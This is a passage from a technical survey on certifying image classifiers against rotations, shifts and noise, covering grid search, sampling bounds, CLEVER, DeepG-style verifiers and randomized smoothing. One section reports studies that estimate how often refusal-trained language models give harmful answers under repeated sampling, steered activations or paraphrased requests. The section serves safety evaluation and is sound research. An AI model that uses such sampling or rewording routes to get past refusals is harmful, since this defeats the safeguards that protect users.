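| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random transformations | 66.0% | 68.6% | 50.6% | 66.1% | 32.9% |

The standard MNIST network looks fairly robust when each digit is tested at a single random transformation, with an accuracy of 94.2%. This accuracy measures the average of $1-p$ over all digits, so the average failure share is 5.8%. If every digit had this share, $0.942^{10}$, or 55%, would survive ten draws. The actual figure was 73%, so the failures are spread unevenly, with some digits failing at many transformations and many digits at only a few.

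At least 47% of the digits survived ten random draws but failed somewhere on the grid. The formula predicts this for digits that fail on a small share of the perturbation set, since a digit that fails on 1% of it survives ten draws 90% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues also counted the grid points at which each image failed. Most images failed at only a small share of the points, but about a tenth of the correctly classified MNIST digits failed at a fifth or more.

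Testing only ten random draws can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. An MNIST network trained to resist pixel noise kept 51.2% accuracy against the worst of ten random draws, but 1.2% against grid search.

Training on random transformations helped a lot on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet. Drawing ten transformations of each training image and training on the one with the largest error worked better, but made training about six times slower. This method raised accuracy under grid search to 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. The training transformations were drawn at random, so the networks had no special opportunity to memorize the grid points.

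### Why gradient search did badly

On all six networks in the table, accuracy was higher after 200 gradient steps than after ten random draws. On the ImageNet network trained with random transformations, accuracy after the gradient steps was even slightly higher than on unaltered photographs.

Getting stuck on low peaks is only one reason a gradient search can fail. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error of individual MNIST digits against angle and shift, they found fewer peaks but large, almost flat areas where the gradient gives little direction. The angles that fooled the ImageNet networks also formed separate bands, so a search that starts between two bands may have to cross angles the network classifies correctly to reach either.

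Gradient search works well for pixel noise because the peaks there tend to be about equally high, so it matters little which one the search finds. Having thousands of parameters probably helps too, since when changing one pixel doesn't increase the error, there are many others to change. A search over only one angle and two shifts has fewer ways to leave a low peak.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found grid search the most effective attack for rotations and shifts. In some of its experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further. This suggests that few images fail only at transformations between the points of a coarser grid, at least when the failing regions are large enough for the finer grid to hit. The finer grid could still miss smaller regions,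 such as the 0.5° by 0.5 by 0.5 pixel box, which needed 20,449 points.

### The failure rate and the 3/k rule

While robust accuracy depends on the worst case, the failure rate of an image is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the perturbation set is a failure:

$$p(x) = P_{\theta \sim D}\big[m(x,\theta) \le 0\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the angles come. If $D$ is uniform, $p$ is simply the failing share of the range. Suppose that a classifier gets an image wrong only between 28° and 30°. If all angles from −30° to 30° are equally likely, the failure rate is 3.3%. If the angles follow a bell curve around 0° with a standard deviation of 10°, it is about 0.12%. The image is not robust under either distribution.

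Sampling without a single failure puts an upper limit on $p$. If $p$ were so large that $(1-p)^k$ was below 0.05, a run of $k$ draws without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the value at which this probability equals 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Draws without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Width in a 60° range |
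|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15.5° |
| 31 | 9.2% | 5.5° |
| 775 | 0.39% | 0.23° |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02° |

So an image that survives ten draws may still fail on a quarter of the range. The 95% applies to each image separately. If 1,000 images in a test set all had a failure rate of $3/k$, about 50 of them would survive $k$ draws and count as robust.

More draws lower the limit but never bring it to zero, and robust accuracy depends on the difference between a tiny failure rate and none. After 10,000 draws without a failure, $p$ may be zero, but an image with a failure rate of one in a million would also show no failures 99% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a probability is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

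A Lipschitz constant limits how narrow a deep failure can be. If the slope is at most 0.2 per degree and the margin is −0.05 at one angle, the margin is negative at every angle less than 0.25° away. At least one side of this interval lies within the range, so the failure takes up at least 1/240 of the range. After 718 random draws without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the margin never falls to −0.05. But a grid of 121 angles spaced 0.5° apart gives the same conclusion with certainty if none of them fails, because every angle is within 0.25° of a grid angle and the margin can fall by at most 0.05 over that distance.

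The failure rate is the more useful quantity for some purposes, such as when a camera tilts by accident and nobody is choosing the worst angle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls robustness to most perturbations probabilistic robustness, and places it between average-case and worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (2025), a comparison of 13 training methods, reports that training against the worst case often improves probabilistic robustness too. The ImageNet networks of Engstrom and colleagues fit this pattern. Their accuracy against one random transformation was 73.2% after training on the worst of ten transformations, compared with 68.6% after training on random ones.

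### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope from samples

Several methods try to extrapolate from a sample to the worst case using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied it to pixel noise. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image is from the nearest misclassified one.

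If the margin of an image is 3 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, no failure lies closer than 3/2 = 1.5 units. This is the reasoning that turns a grid into a proof, applied to a single point. The margin is easy to compute, so the difficulty is in finding the steepest slope. CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random images within a distance of 5 from the original, compute the slope of the margin at each, and keep the steepest.
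2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a type of curve with a finite upper end.
4. Take the upper end as the steepest slope, and divide the margin by it.

Ideally, the maxima cluster below the true limit, and the shape of the cluster indicates how much higher the limit is. Weng and colleagues checked the curve's fit to the maxima with a standard statistical test, and for nearly all images they found no significant mismatch. But such a test covers only the sampled slopes. By the 3/k rule, 512,000 samples could easily miss a steeper region that takes up a few millionths of the volume.

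To check the scores, Weng and colleagues attacked the same images on 11 networks. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, so a valid lower bound cannot exceed that limit. On two of the three ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the distance found by the stronger attack for at most 4% of images. On the third, Inception-v3, it did so for 15% to 25%, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small.

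The average CLEVER scores for smaller networks contain larger errors. On an MNIST network with a defence called bounded ReLU, the attack reached the least likely class at an average distance of 2.35, but the average CLEVER score for the same images was 3.31. On a simple CIFAR-10 network, the averages for the easiest wrong class were 0.26 for the attack and 0.60 for CLEVER. The score therefore can't have been a lower bound for every image on either network, and where it was below the attack distance, a better attack might still have shown that it was too high.

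Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructed a case where CLEVER's estimate is far too high. The case can be built from any fragile network by adding a step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels per unit. This hardly changes the network's answers, since digital images usually have about that many levels already. But a rounded value stays constant between two levels and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Random samples practically never land on a jump, so CLEVER finds no slope and gives the fragile network an excellent score.

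CLEVER requires a Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which give the function a Lipschitz constant but can be so narrow that the samples almost certainly miss them. He also argued that on a computer every function is either constant or moves in tiny jumps, because numbers have finite precision. The resulting errors are hard to predict, and CLEVER gives no warning when they occur.

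Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step. Designers can compute slopes as if the step weren't there, because rounded and unrounded images are almost the same. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network, rounding no longer inflated the score. For a random wrong class, the average score was 0.36 without rounding, 0.26 when the network first reduced each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.28 when it first compressed the image as a JPEG.

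This deals with rounding that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who removes the rounding may get reasonable estimates. It doesn't help if a network has steep regions that nobody knows about. The slope estimate in GeoRobust has the same weakness.

### Finding rare failures by splitting

If failures are too rare for plain sampling, a program can approach them in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts a technique called adaptive multi-level splitting to do this. The program draws 10,000 random members of the perturbation set and keeps the 10% with the lowest margins. The highest margin among those kept becomes the cut-off. The program copies the kept members until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take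 the margin above the cut-off. It then selects the lowest 10% again and repeats the process until the cut-off reaches zero.

Each round corresponds to a factor of one tenth. If the program needs six rounds to get close to zero, and 40% of the last group are failures, the estimated failure rate is

$$0.1^6 \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Plain sampling would need about 7.5 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure.

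Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark contains 500 properties that the network should satisfy for every input in some region. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of them have counterexamples and the other 328 have none. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in three seconds per property. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws per property took about three minutes per property and missed eight. For those eight, the 3/k rule gives an upper limit of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ on the failure rate, which may well be correct even though each property has a counterexample.

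When no failure exists, the margins never reach zero and splitting would go on forever, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a preset value, $P_{\min}$. In an experiment with pixel noise on MNIST, where each digit has 784 pixels, $P_{\min}$ was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. If the failures filled a block covering 70% of the allowed range of every pixel, the block's share of the perturbation set would be $0.7^{784}$, or about $10^{-121}$, and even a correct estimate would be below the cut-off. With this many pixels, a tiny failure rate doesn't mean that the failures are hard for an attacker to find.

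The share of images with an estimate of zero is thus a search result, which Webb and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the share of robust images. They compare it with a certified lower bound for 50 MNIST digits. The certification method ran out of memory for noise of 0.2 and 0.3, where splitting still gave a result. They state that their method may be unsuitable against a deliberate adversary, because the failures may occupy a share smaller than $P_{\min}$, or even exactly zero.

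Splitting also depends on the margin being low around a failure, so that the rounds gradually move the samples toward it. If the margin stays high right up to the edge of a narrow failure, the early rounds are likely to discard the samples nearest to it.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models raise the same problem because their output is partly random. A model may refuse a harmful request nearly every time and still comply once in several thousand attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words at random according to their probability, it gave at least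 one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer with a probability of 10% under the altered model and 0.01% under the original therefore counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, some of which are below $10^{-10}$.

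Splitting also works on language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of it to estimate probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ and proposes new scoring rules for judging such estimates.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test with 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 further requests. They converted each request's probability $q$ of a harmful answer to a score, $-\log(-\log q)$. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

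For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because repeated sampling required too much computation. A model can express the same information in many other ways, which Angell and colleagues want their estimates to include.

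These forecasts are easier to check than a CLEVER score because they concern the highest value among a stated number of draws. Anyone who can make that many draws can compare the forecast with the result. The method doesn't estimate the maximum over all possible requests, which would be the counterpart of robust accuracy.

The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Even harmless rewording can make a large difference. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase one request in 25 ways, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst paraphrase.

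## How a verifier proves robustness over a whole range of transformations

Random draws can't prove an image robust, and a grid can do so only with a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Verifiers for rotation, shifting and scaling usually avoid needing this constant by working in two steps. For rotation, they first compute limits on the value each pixel can take as the angle varies, without using the network. These limits define a set of images, called the relaxation, that contains every rotated version of the original. To prove robustness, the verifier then tries to find a positive lower bound on the network's margin over the whole relaxation.

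The limits become too loose if the angle varies a lot, so verifiers divide the range into intervals and prove each one separately. A verifier certifies an image only if the proof succeeds on every interval. With 1° intervals from −30° to 30°, it needs 47,040 pairs of limits for a single MNIST digit, one pair for each of the 784 pixels on each of the 60 intervals.

Computing the pixel limits can take much longer than passing them through the network. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) timed both steps for a batch of 256 digit images. Semantify-NN, an earlier verifier, took 33 seconds to compute the limits, while passing limits through the network took less than 4 milliseconds.

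### One pixel between two numbers or two lines

Suppose an image is rotated by 0° to 6°, and one pixel starts at 0.10 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It brightens by 0.10 per degree up to 3° and by 0.14 per degree after that, so it reaches 0.40 at 3° and 0.82 at 6°. Real pixel curves are more irregular, but they have the same kind of kink wherever the source point crosses into a new square of four pixels.

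The simplest enclosure is an interval. The pixel's value $p$ always lies between 0.10 and 0.82, a width of 0.72. Two sloped lines enclose it much more tightly:

$$0.12\,\theta + 0.04 \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; 0.12\,\theta + 0.10.$$

At any given angle, the lines are only 0.06 apart.

The lines also capture how pixels change together. Suppose a neighbouring pixel $q$ follows the same curve as $p$, so that $p - q$ is zero at every angle. With intervals, the verifier has to allow for $p = 0.82$ and $q = 0.10$ in the same image, although this would require rotating the picture by 6° and by 0° at once. The difference $p - q$ can therefore be anything from −0.72 to 0.72. With lines, the verifier applies both pixels' limits at the same angle, so the difference stays between −0.06 and 0.06. Image classifiers compute many such differences, for example to detect edges.

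### How DeepG turns samples into a proof

In 2019, Balunović and colleagues published DeepG, a verifier that computes such lines automatically. Cohen and colleagues describe its method in three steps, shown here for the lower line.

**Fit a line to samples.** DeepG computes the pixel's value at several angles, then looks for the line that is closest to these values on average without going above any of them. For the example pixel, samples at 0°, 2°, 4° and 6° have values 0.10, 0.30, 0.54 and 0.82, and the best line is $0.12\,\theta + 0.06$. It touches the samples at 2° and 4° and lies 0.04 below the other two.

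This line is not yet a valid lower bound. At 3° its value is 0.42, but the pixel's value is 0.40, so the enclosure leaves out the image rotated by 3°. A proof based on this enclosure could certify an image that fails at that angle.

**Bound the slope of the error.** The residual is the pixel's value minus the line,

$$r(\theta) = p(\theta) - (0.12\,\theta + 0.06).$$

DeepG needs a number $L$ that the slope of the residual never exceeds. It can derive one from how fast the source point moves and how much neighbouring pixels differ. Suppose this shows only that the example pixel's slope lies between 0.07 and 0.17 per degree. Subtracting the line's slope of 0.12 gives $L = 0.05$. The true maximum is 0.02, but an overestimate only loosens the final limit. Finding a valid $L$ takes little computation because it involves a known formula for one pixel rather than a whole network.

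**Shift the line.** Cut the interval, of width $w$, into $N$ equal cells and compute the residual at the midpoint $c_i$ of each cell. As with a grid of margins, the slope limit then gives a value that the residual can't fall below anywhere:

$$\delta = \min_i\, r(c_i) - \frac{L\,w}{2N}.$$

If $\delta$ is negative, adding it to the line moves the line down far enough to be valid at every angle. For the example pixel, with $w = 6°$ and $L = 0.05$, it works out as follows:

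| Cells | Lowest residual at a midpoint | Allowance $Lw/(2N)$ | Correction $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.020 | 0.050 | −0.070 |
| 6 | −0.010 | 0.025 | −0.035 |
| 30 | −0.018 | 0.005 | −0.023 |

The best possible correction is −0.020, because the true lowest residual is −0.02 at 3°. With 30 cells, the lower line becomes $0.12\,\theta + 0.037$. The same procedure gives an upper line of $0.12\,\theta + 0.103$, so the two lines are 0.066 apart, compared with 0.06 for the tightest pair.

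Sampling yields a proof only because of this shift. The shift would make any starting line valid, but a badly chosen line would have to move a long way and would give a loose bound. Cohen and colleagues found that fitting the line to samples makes the certificates significantly more precise, but that using more than ten samples brings hardly any further gain.

The formula with equal cells comes from Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues' version of the method. The original DeepG starts with a few cells and keeps splitting the one with the lowest bound until the error is within a preset tolerance. That takes fewer evaluations, but each split depends on the previous one, so the method is hard to run on a graphics card. In one setting for MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues used 247 equal cells for each 1° interval. Their largest value of $L$ was 29, apparently per radian, or about 0.5 per degree,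 so the allowance was about 0.001.

### Super-DeepG: the same lines without a solver

To fit its lines, DeepG runs a general-purpose solver separately for every pixel. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues released in April 2026, finds the same lines with a direct formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because a line that touched none could move up and be closer to them all. For each sample, the program finds the slopes that keep a line through it below all the other samples, then picks the slope that brings the line closest to them on average. In the example, a line through the sample at 2° can have any slope from 0.10 to 0.12, and 0.12 gives the best fit.

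These calculations are simple enough for a graphics card to handle all pixels at once. The method also works for two parameters, such as horizontal and vertical shifts, but the lines become planes that touch three samples, and the correction needs $N^2$ cells instead of $N$.

### PWL: several lines per pixel

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* introduced PWL, which uses several lines on each side of the curve. The lower limit at each angle is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper limit is the lowest of the upper lines. For the example pixel, the two lower lines $0.10\,\theta + 0.10$ and $0.14\,\theta - 0.02$ together follow the curve exactly.

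Extra upper lines don't help here, because the lowest of several lines always forms a roof shape, which can't follow a curve that sags in the middle. The best upper limit is still the straight line $0.12\,\theta + 0.10$. The gap between the limits is therefore 0.06 at 3° and shrinks to zero at both ends, and the enclosed area is half the area between the two parallel lines.

PWL divides the interval into parts and fits one line to the samples in each part. Each line must stay below all the samples in the interval, not just those in its own part. PWL then shifts the result as DeepG does. On one convolutional MNIST network, using two lines per side instead of one raised the share of digits verified for rotations up to 10 degrees from 20% to 48%, without splitting the range into intervals.

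PWL is slow, partly because of how it searches for the correction. Durand and colleagues reimplemented it with fewer splitting steps and processed the pixels in parallel. For rotations of 5 degrees, their version cut the time per CIFAR-10 photograph from 910 to 99 seconds and produced slightly tighter limits.

### Semantify-NN and the Fast Geometric Verifier: intervals only

Semantify-NN encodes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so tools made for pixel noise can process the transformation and network together. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that the resulting bounds are often loose. DeepG treats the whole transformation as one function of the angle, whereas a method that processes it one operation at a time accumulates errors at each step.

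Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of 3 × 3 pixels that is enlarged or shrunk by up to 2%. The top left pixel has the value 0.55, and its neighbours have 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. After the scaling, its value is a weighted average in which its old value has a weight between 0.96 and 1, the neighbours to the right and below each have at most 0.02, and the diagonal neighbour has almost none. Interval arithmetic takes the largest possible value of every weight at once, which gives a maximum of 0.57. But the neighbours only gain weight when the pixel itself loses some, so the true maximum is 0.55. The computed interval, from 0.53 to 0.57, is about twice as wide as the true one.

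Yang and colleagues accept this looseness in exchange for speed. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes the source points and weights once for each interval of angles and reuses them for every image, since they don't depend on the image. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and the program stores only the nonzero ones. This makes FGV fast enough to divide the range into very small intervals. In the comparison by Cohen and colleagues, it used intervals of 0.0002° for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, or 100,000 intervals per image.

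Yang and colleagues also trained networks to be easier to verify, using a method they call Certified Geometric Training. For each batch of images, the training program picks a small random interval of transformations and uses FGV to compute the worst scores the network could give over that interval. By the end of training, the error calculated from these worst-case scores makes up half of the total error that the program is designed to reduce.

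For shifts of up to 2 pixels, FGV certified 89.8% of MNIST digits on a network trained this way, but none on a network trained on randomly shifted digits. The second network had slightly higher clean accuracy, and an MNIST network that Engstrom and colleagues trained similarly kept 95.8% accuracy under grid search. The zero is therefore probably due mostly to loose bounds rather than actual failures.

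The same thing happened with a network that steers a car. After ordinary training, FGV's bounds allowed every steering angle from −90° to 90° for camera images rotated by up to 2°, so they proved nothing. After certified training, the bounds were 5.4° apart on average.

### Running times on the same task

Cohen and colleagues compared the verifiers on MNIST rotations up to 30 degrees, using the network that classified 98 of 100 unrotated digits correctly.

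| Verifier | Interval size | Certified | Seconds per digit | Ran on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 | processor |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 | processor |
| PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 | processor |
| FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.8 | graphics card |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 0.13 | graphics card |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 | graphics card |

At an interval size of 1°, Super-DeepG was 526 times faster than DeepG, partly because DeepG can't use a graphics card. The processor also matters. When Yang and colleagues ran DeepG on the same task on a different machine, it took 19 seconds per digit instead of 48 and certified 86%. The time for PWL comes from its original publication, so it isn't strictly comparable either.

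Cohen and colleagues also ran FGV and Super-DeepG on networks trained for FGV, with interval sizes chosen so that both certified about the same share of images. On MNIST, FGV was much faster, certifying 94.2% of images at 0.002 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 94.3% at 0.17 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG was slightly faster, taking 0.97 seconds per image compared with 1.04 for FGV.

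### Bounding a neuron

The verifier then uses the limits on the pixel values to calculate limits on the margin. Most of the networks in these tests consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum and then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A neuron might compute $z = p - q + 0.1$ from the two example pixels. With intervals for the pixels, the bounds on $z$ are −0.62 and 0.82, so the verifier can't determine whether ReLU will set it to zero. With the tightest sloped lines, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.16. Since $z$ is then always positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the verifier loses no precision.

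If the neuron computes $z = p - q$ instead, the lines give a range from −0.06 to 0.06. ReLU now has a kink inside the range, and the verifier encloses it between two lines as well:

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{z + 0.06}{2}.$$

The upper line meets ReLU at both ends of the range. In the middle, at $z = 0$, it allows an output of 0.03, although the true output is 0. The line $z$, or any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, would also be a valid lower limit.

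Every neuron with such a kink adds some slack, and the slack can grow from layer to layer. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* gives this as a reason tighter pixel limits helped little on a two-layer network.

Methods of this kind are called linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis. CROWN, a widely used one, starts from the margin and works backwards through the network, replacing each neuron with whichever of its lines gives a safe lower bound, until only the inputs are left. If the pixel limits are also linear in the angle, the result is a linear function of the angle, so its lowest value is at one end of the interval.

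Suppose that the margin in the example is

$$m = 0.05 - z + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Replacing ReLU by its lower limit of 0 gives $m \ge 0.05 - z$, and replacing it by the other lower line, $z$, gives $m \ge 0.05 + z$. Both bounds can be as low as −0.01, so neither is enough for a proof.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can still find a proof by considering two cases. If $z$ is negative or zero, ReLU outputs 0, and the margin is $0.05 - z$, which is at least 0.05. If $z$ is positive, ReLU outputs $z$, and the margin is $0.05 + z$, which is more than 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete.

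A branch-and-bound verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain, makes one case for each sign, and computes a new bound for each case. It drops the cases with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds an input in the relaxation with a negative margin.

With $k$ uncertain neurons there are up to $2^k$ cases, although the program usually doesn't have to check them all. The PWL experiments used a verifier called VENUS, which gives each uncertain neuron a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to an optimization program. One of the test networks had six layers of 256 neurons. With a single line on each side of a pixel's curve and a limit of 30 minutes per digit, VENUS reached a decision for only 12% to 26% of the digits, depending on the transformation. Durand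 and colleagues also used VENUS, on a network that recognizes traffic signs. VENUS took almost an hour and a half per image on average and certified none of the images against camera movements.

Verifiers can split the range of angles instead of the neurons. This tightens the pixel limits, but the program has to recompute them and rerun the network verifier for each part. PWL's extra lines are meant to avoid this repetition by tightening the limits while the network verifier runs only once.

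### Counterexamples that match no real rotation

VENUS is a complete verifier, but only for the relaxed problem. Any counterexample it finds is an image in the relaxation, not necessarily a rotated version of the original.

Suppose the margin in the example is $m = 0.05 - p + q$. The two pixels are always equal, so the true margin is 0.05 at every angle. But at 3°, the pixel limits allow $p = 0.46$ and $q = 0.40$, which gives a margin of −0.01. A complete verifier will report these pixel values as a counterexample, even though no rotation produces them. Such a counterexample is called spurious.

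Splitting the interval at 3° removes the gap, because the curve is straight on each half and the upper and lower lines coincide. The verifier can then prove a margin of 0.05. Branching on neurons can't remove the gap, because the margin contains no ReLU and the bound of −0.01 is exact for the relaxed problem. PWL's extra lines don't remove it either, since the gap at 3° is still 0.06.

A counterexample also includes an angle, so one can rotate the original image by that angle and run the classifier on the result. If the classifier gets it wrong, the failure is real, just as if a grid search had found it. Otherwise, the image remains undecided.

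The PWL experiments contain some spurious counterexamples, provided that both runs used the same 50 digits. The transformation was a small shear and the network had only two layers, so VENUS could decide every digit. With one line per side, it verified 20% of the digits and found counterexamples for the rest. With two lines per side, it verified 26%. At least three digits therefore had a counterexample under the looser relaxation but were proved robust under the tighter one. No real shear could make the network fail on those digits, so their counterexamples were spurious.

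The share of images without a counterexample is therefore not a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. In this experiment that share was 20%, but the tighter relaxation proved that robust accuracy was at least 26%.

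## How randomized smoothing gives a certified bound

DeepG and similar verifiers propagate bounds through every layer of a network, which becomes slow and imprecise for large networks. Randomized smoothing only needs the network's predictions. It builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on random draws. Such draws can't show that the network's failure rate is exactly zero, but a proof for the new classifier only requires that rate to be sufficiently far below one half.

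### The vote and the certified radius

A brightness change of $b$ adds $b$ to every pixel. To smooth a network over brightness, a program draws many random values of $b$ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It runs the network, called the base classifier, on each altered copy of the image and returns the class predicted most often. For a random draw of $b$, the base classifier gives the correct class with probability $p$.

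If an attacker first brightens the image by $a$, each copy has a total change of $a$ plus a random amount. The vote is the same as before, except that the bell curve is now centred on $a$. The attacker gains most if all the base classifier's errors lie together at the bright end, beyond some threshold. Since a share $p$ of the original draws fell below that threshold, it lies at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the attack, the share of correct votes is

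$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{a}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as

$$a < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, it is 0.51 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues derive the general version of this argument in *TSS* from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests that identifies the worst possible arrangement of the errors. The proof therefore holds for any base classifier.

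The formula depends on several conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian. Other kinds of noise have their own formulas, and Li and colleagues certified more images against blur with exponential noise.
- The parameters add up, so that a change by $a$ followed by a change by $b$ equals a single change by $a+b$. Brightness meets this condition only if the software doesn't cut pixel values off at 0 and 1. With a cut-off, a pixel at 0.8 that is brightened by 0.3 and then darkened by 0.3 ends up at 0.7.
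- The correct class has more than half of the votes.
- With several parameters, such as two shifts, the noise has the same $\sigma$ for each, and the radius limits the total distance $\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}$.

The last requirement on $p$ can be relaxed if one also has an upper limit $p_B$ on the share of the runner-up class. The radius is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

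If the correct class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, this gives 0.77σ, while the simpler formula gives 0.25σ.

*Position* (2025) points out that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier has no guarantee when deployed on its own. It also has to classify noisy images accurately. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that ordinary networks do this poorly, which is why researchers usually train them on such images.

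### How the number of votes limits the radius

The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample. It first uses a small batch of votes to guess the winning class. It then uses a fresh, larger batch to compute a lower confidence bound on $p$ for that class, and puts this bound into the formula in place of $p$. If 900 of 1,000 votes agree and the permitted error probability is 0.001, the bound is about 86.7%, which gives a radius of 1.11σ instead of the 1.28σ that $p = 0.9$ would give.

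An error probability of 0.001 means that if the smoothed classifier is not robust on an image, at most one certification run in 1,000 would wrongly certify that image. The expected number of false certificates in a test set of 500 images is therefore at most 0.5.

Even if all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound stays below 1. It is $0.001^{1/n}$, by the same reasoning as the 3/k rule but with 0.001 in place of 0.05. The number of votes therefore sets a maximum radius:

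| Votes, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |

Suppose a claim covers all changes up to 3σ, and the base classifier is right on every noisy copy of every test image. The certified accuracy is 0% with 1,000 votes per image and 100% with 100,000, even though the model is the same.

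The limit explains one of Li and colleagues' results. They certified ImageNet classifiers against shifts of up to 100 pixels, using 100,000 votes per image and three noise levels. With $\sigma = 20$ pixels, the smoothed classifier got 70.0% of the unshifted images right, but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at this noise level is 3.81 × 20 = 76 pixels, so no image could have been certified at 100 pixels. That would take about 24 million votes. With $\sigma = 30$, the limit is 114 pixels, and the certified accuracy was 50.0%.

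More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognize, so no single noise level works well for both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this trade-off.

### Abstention

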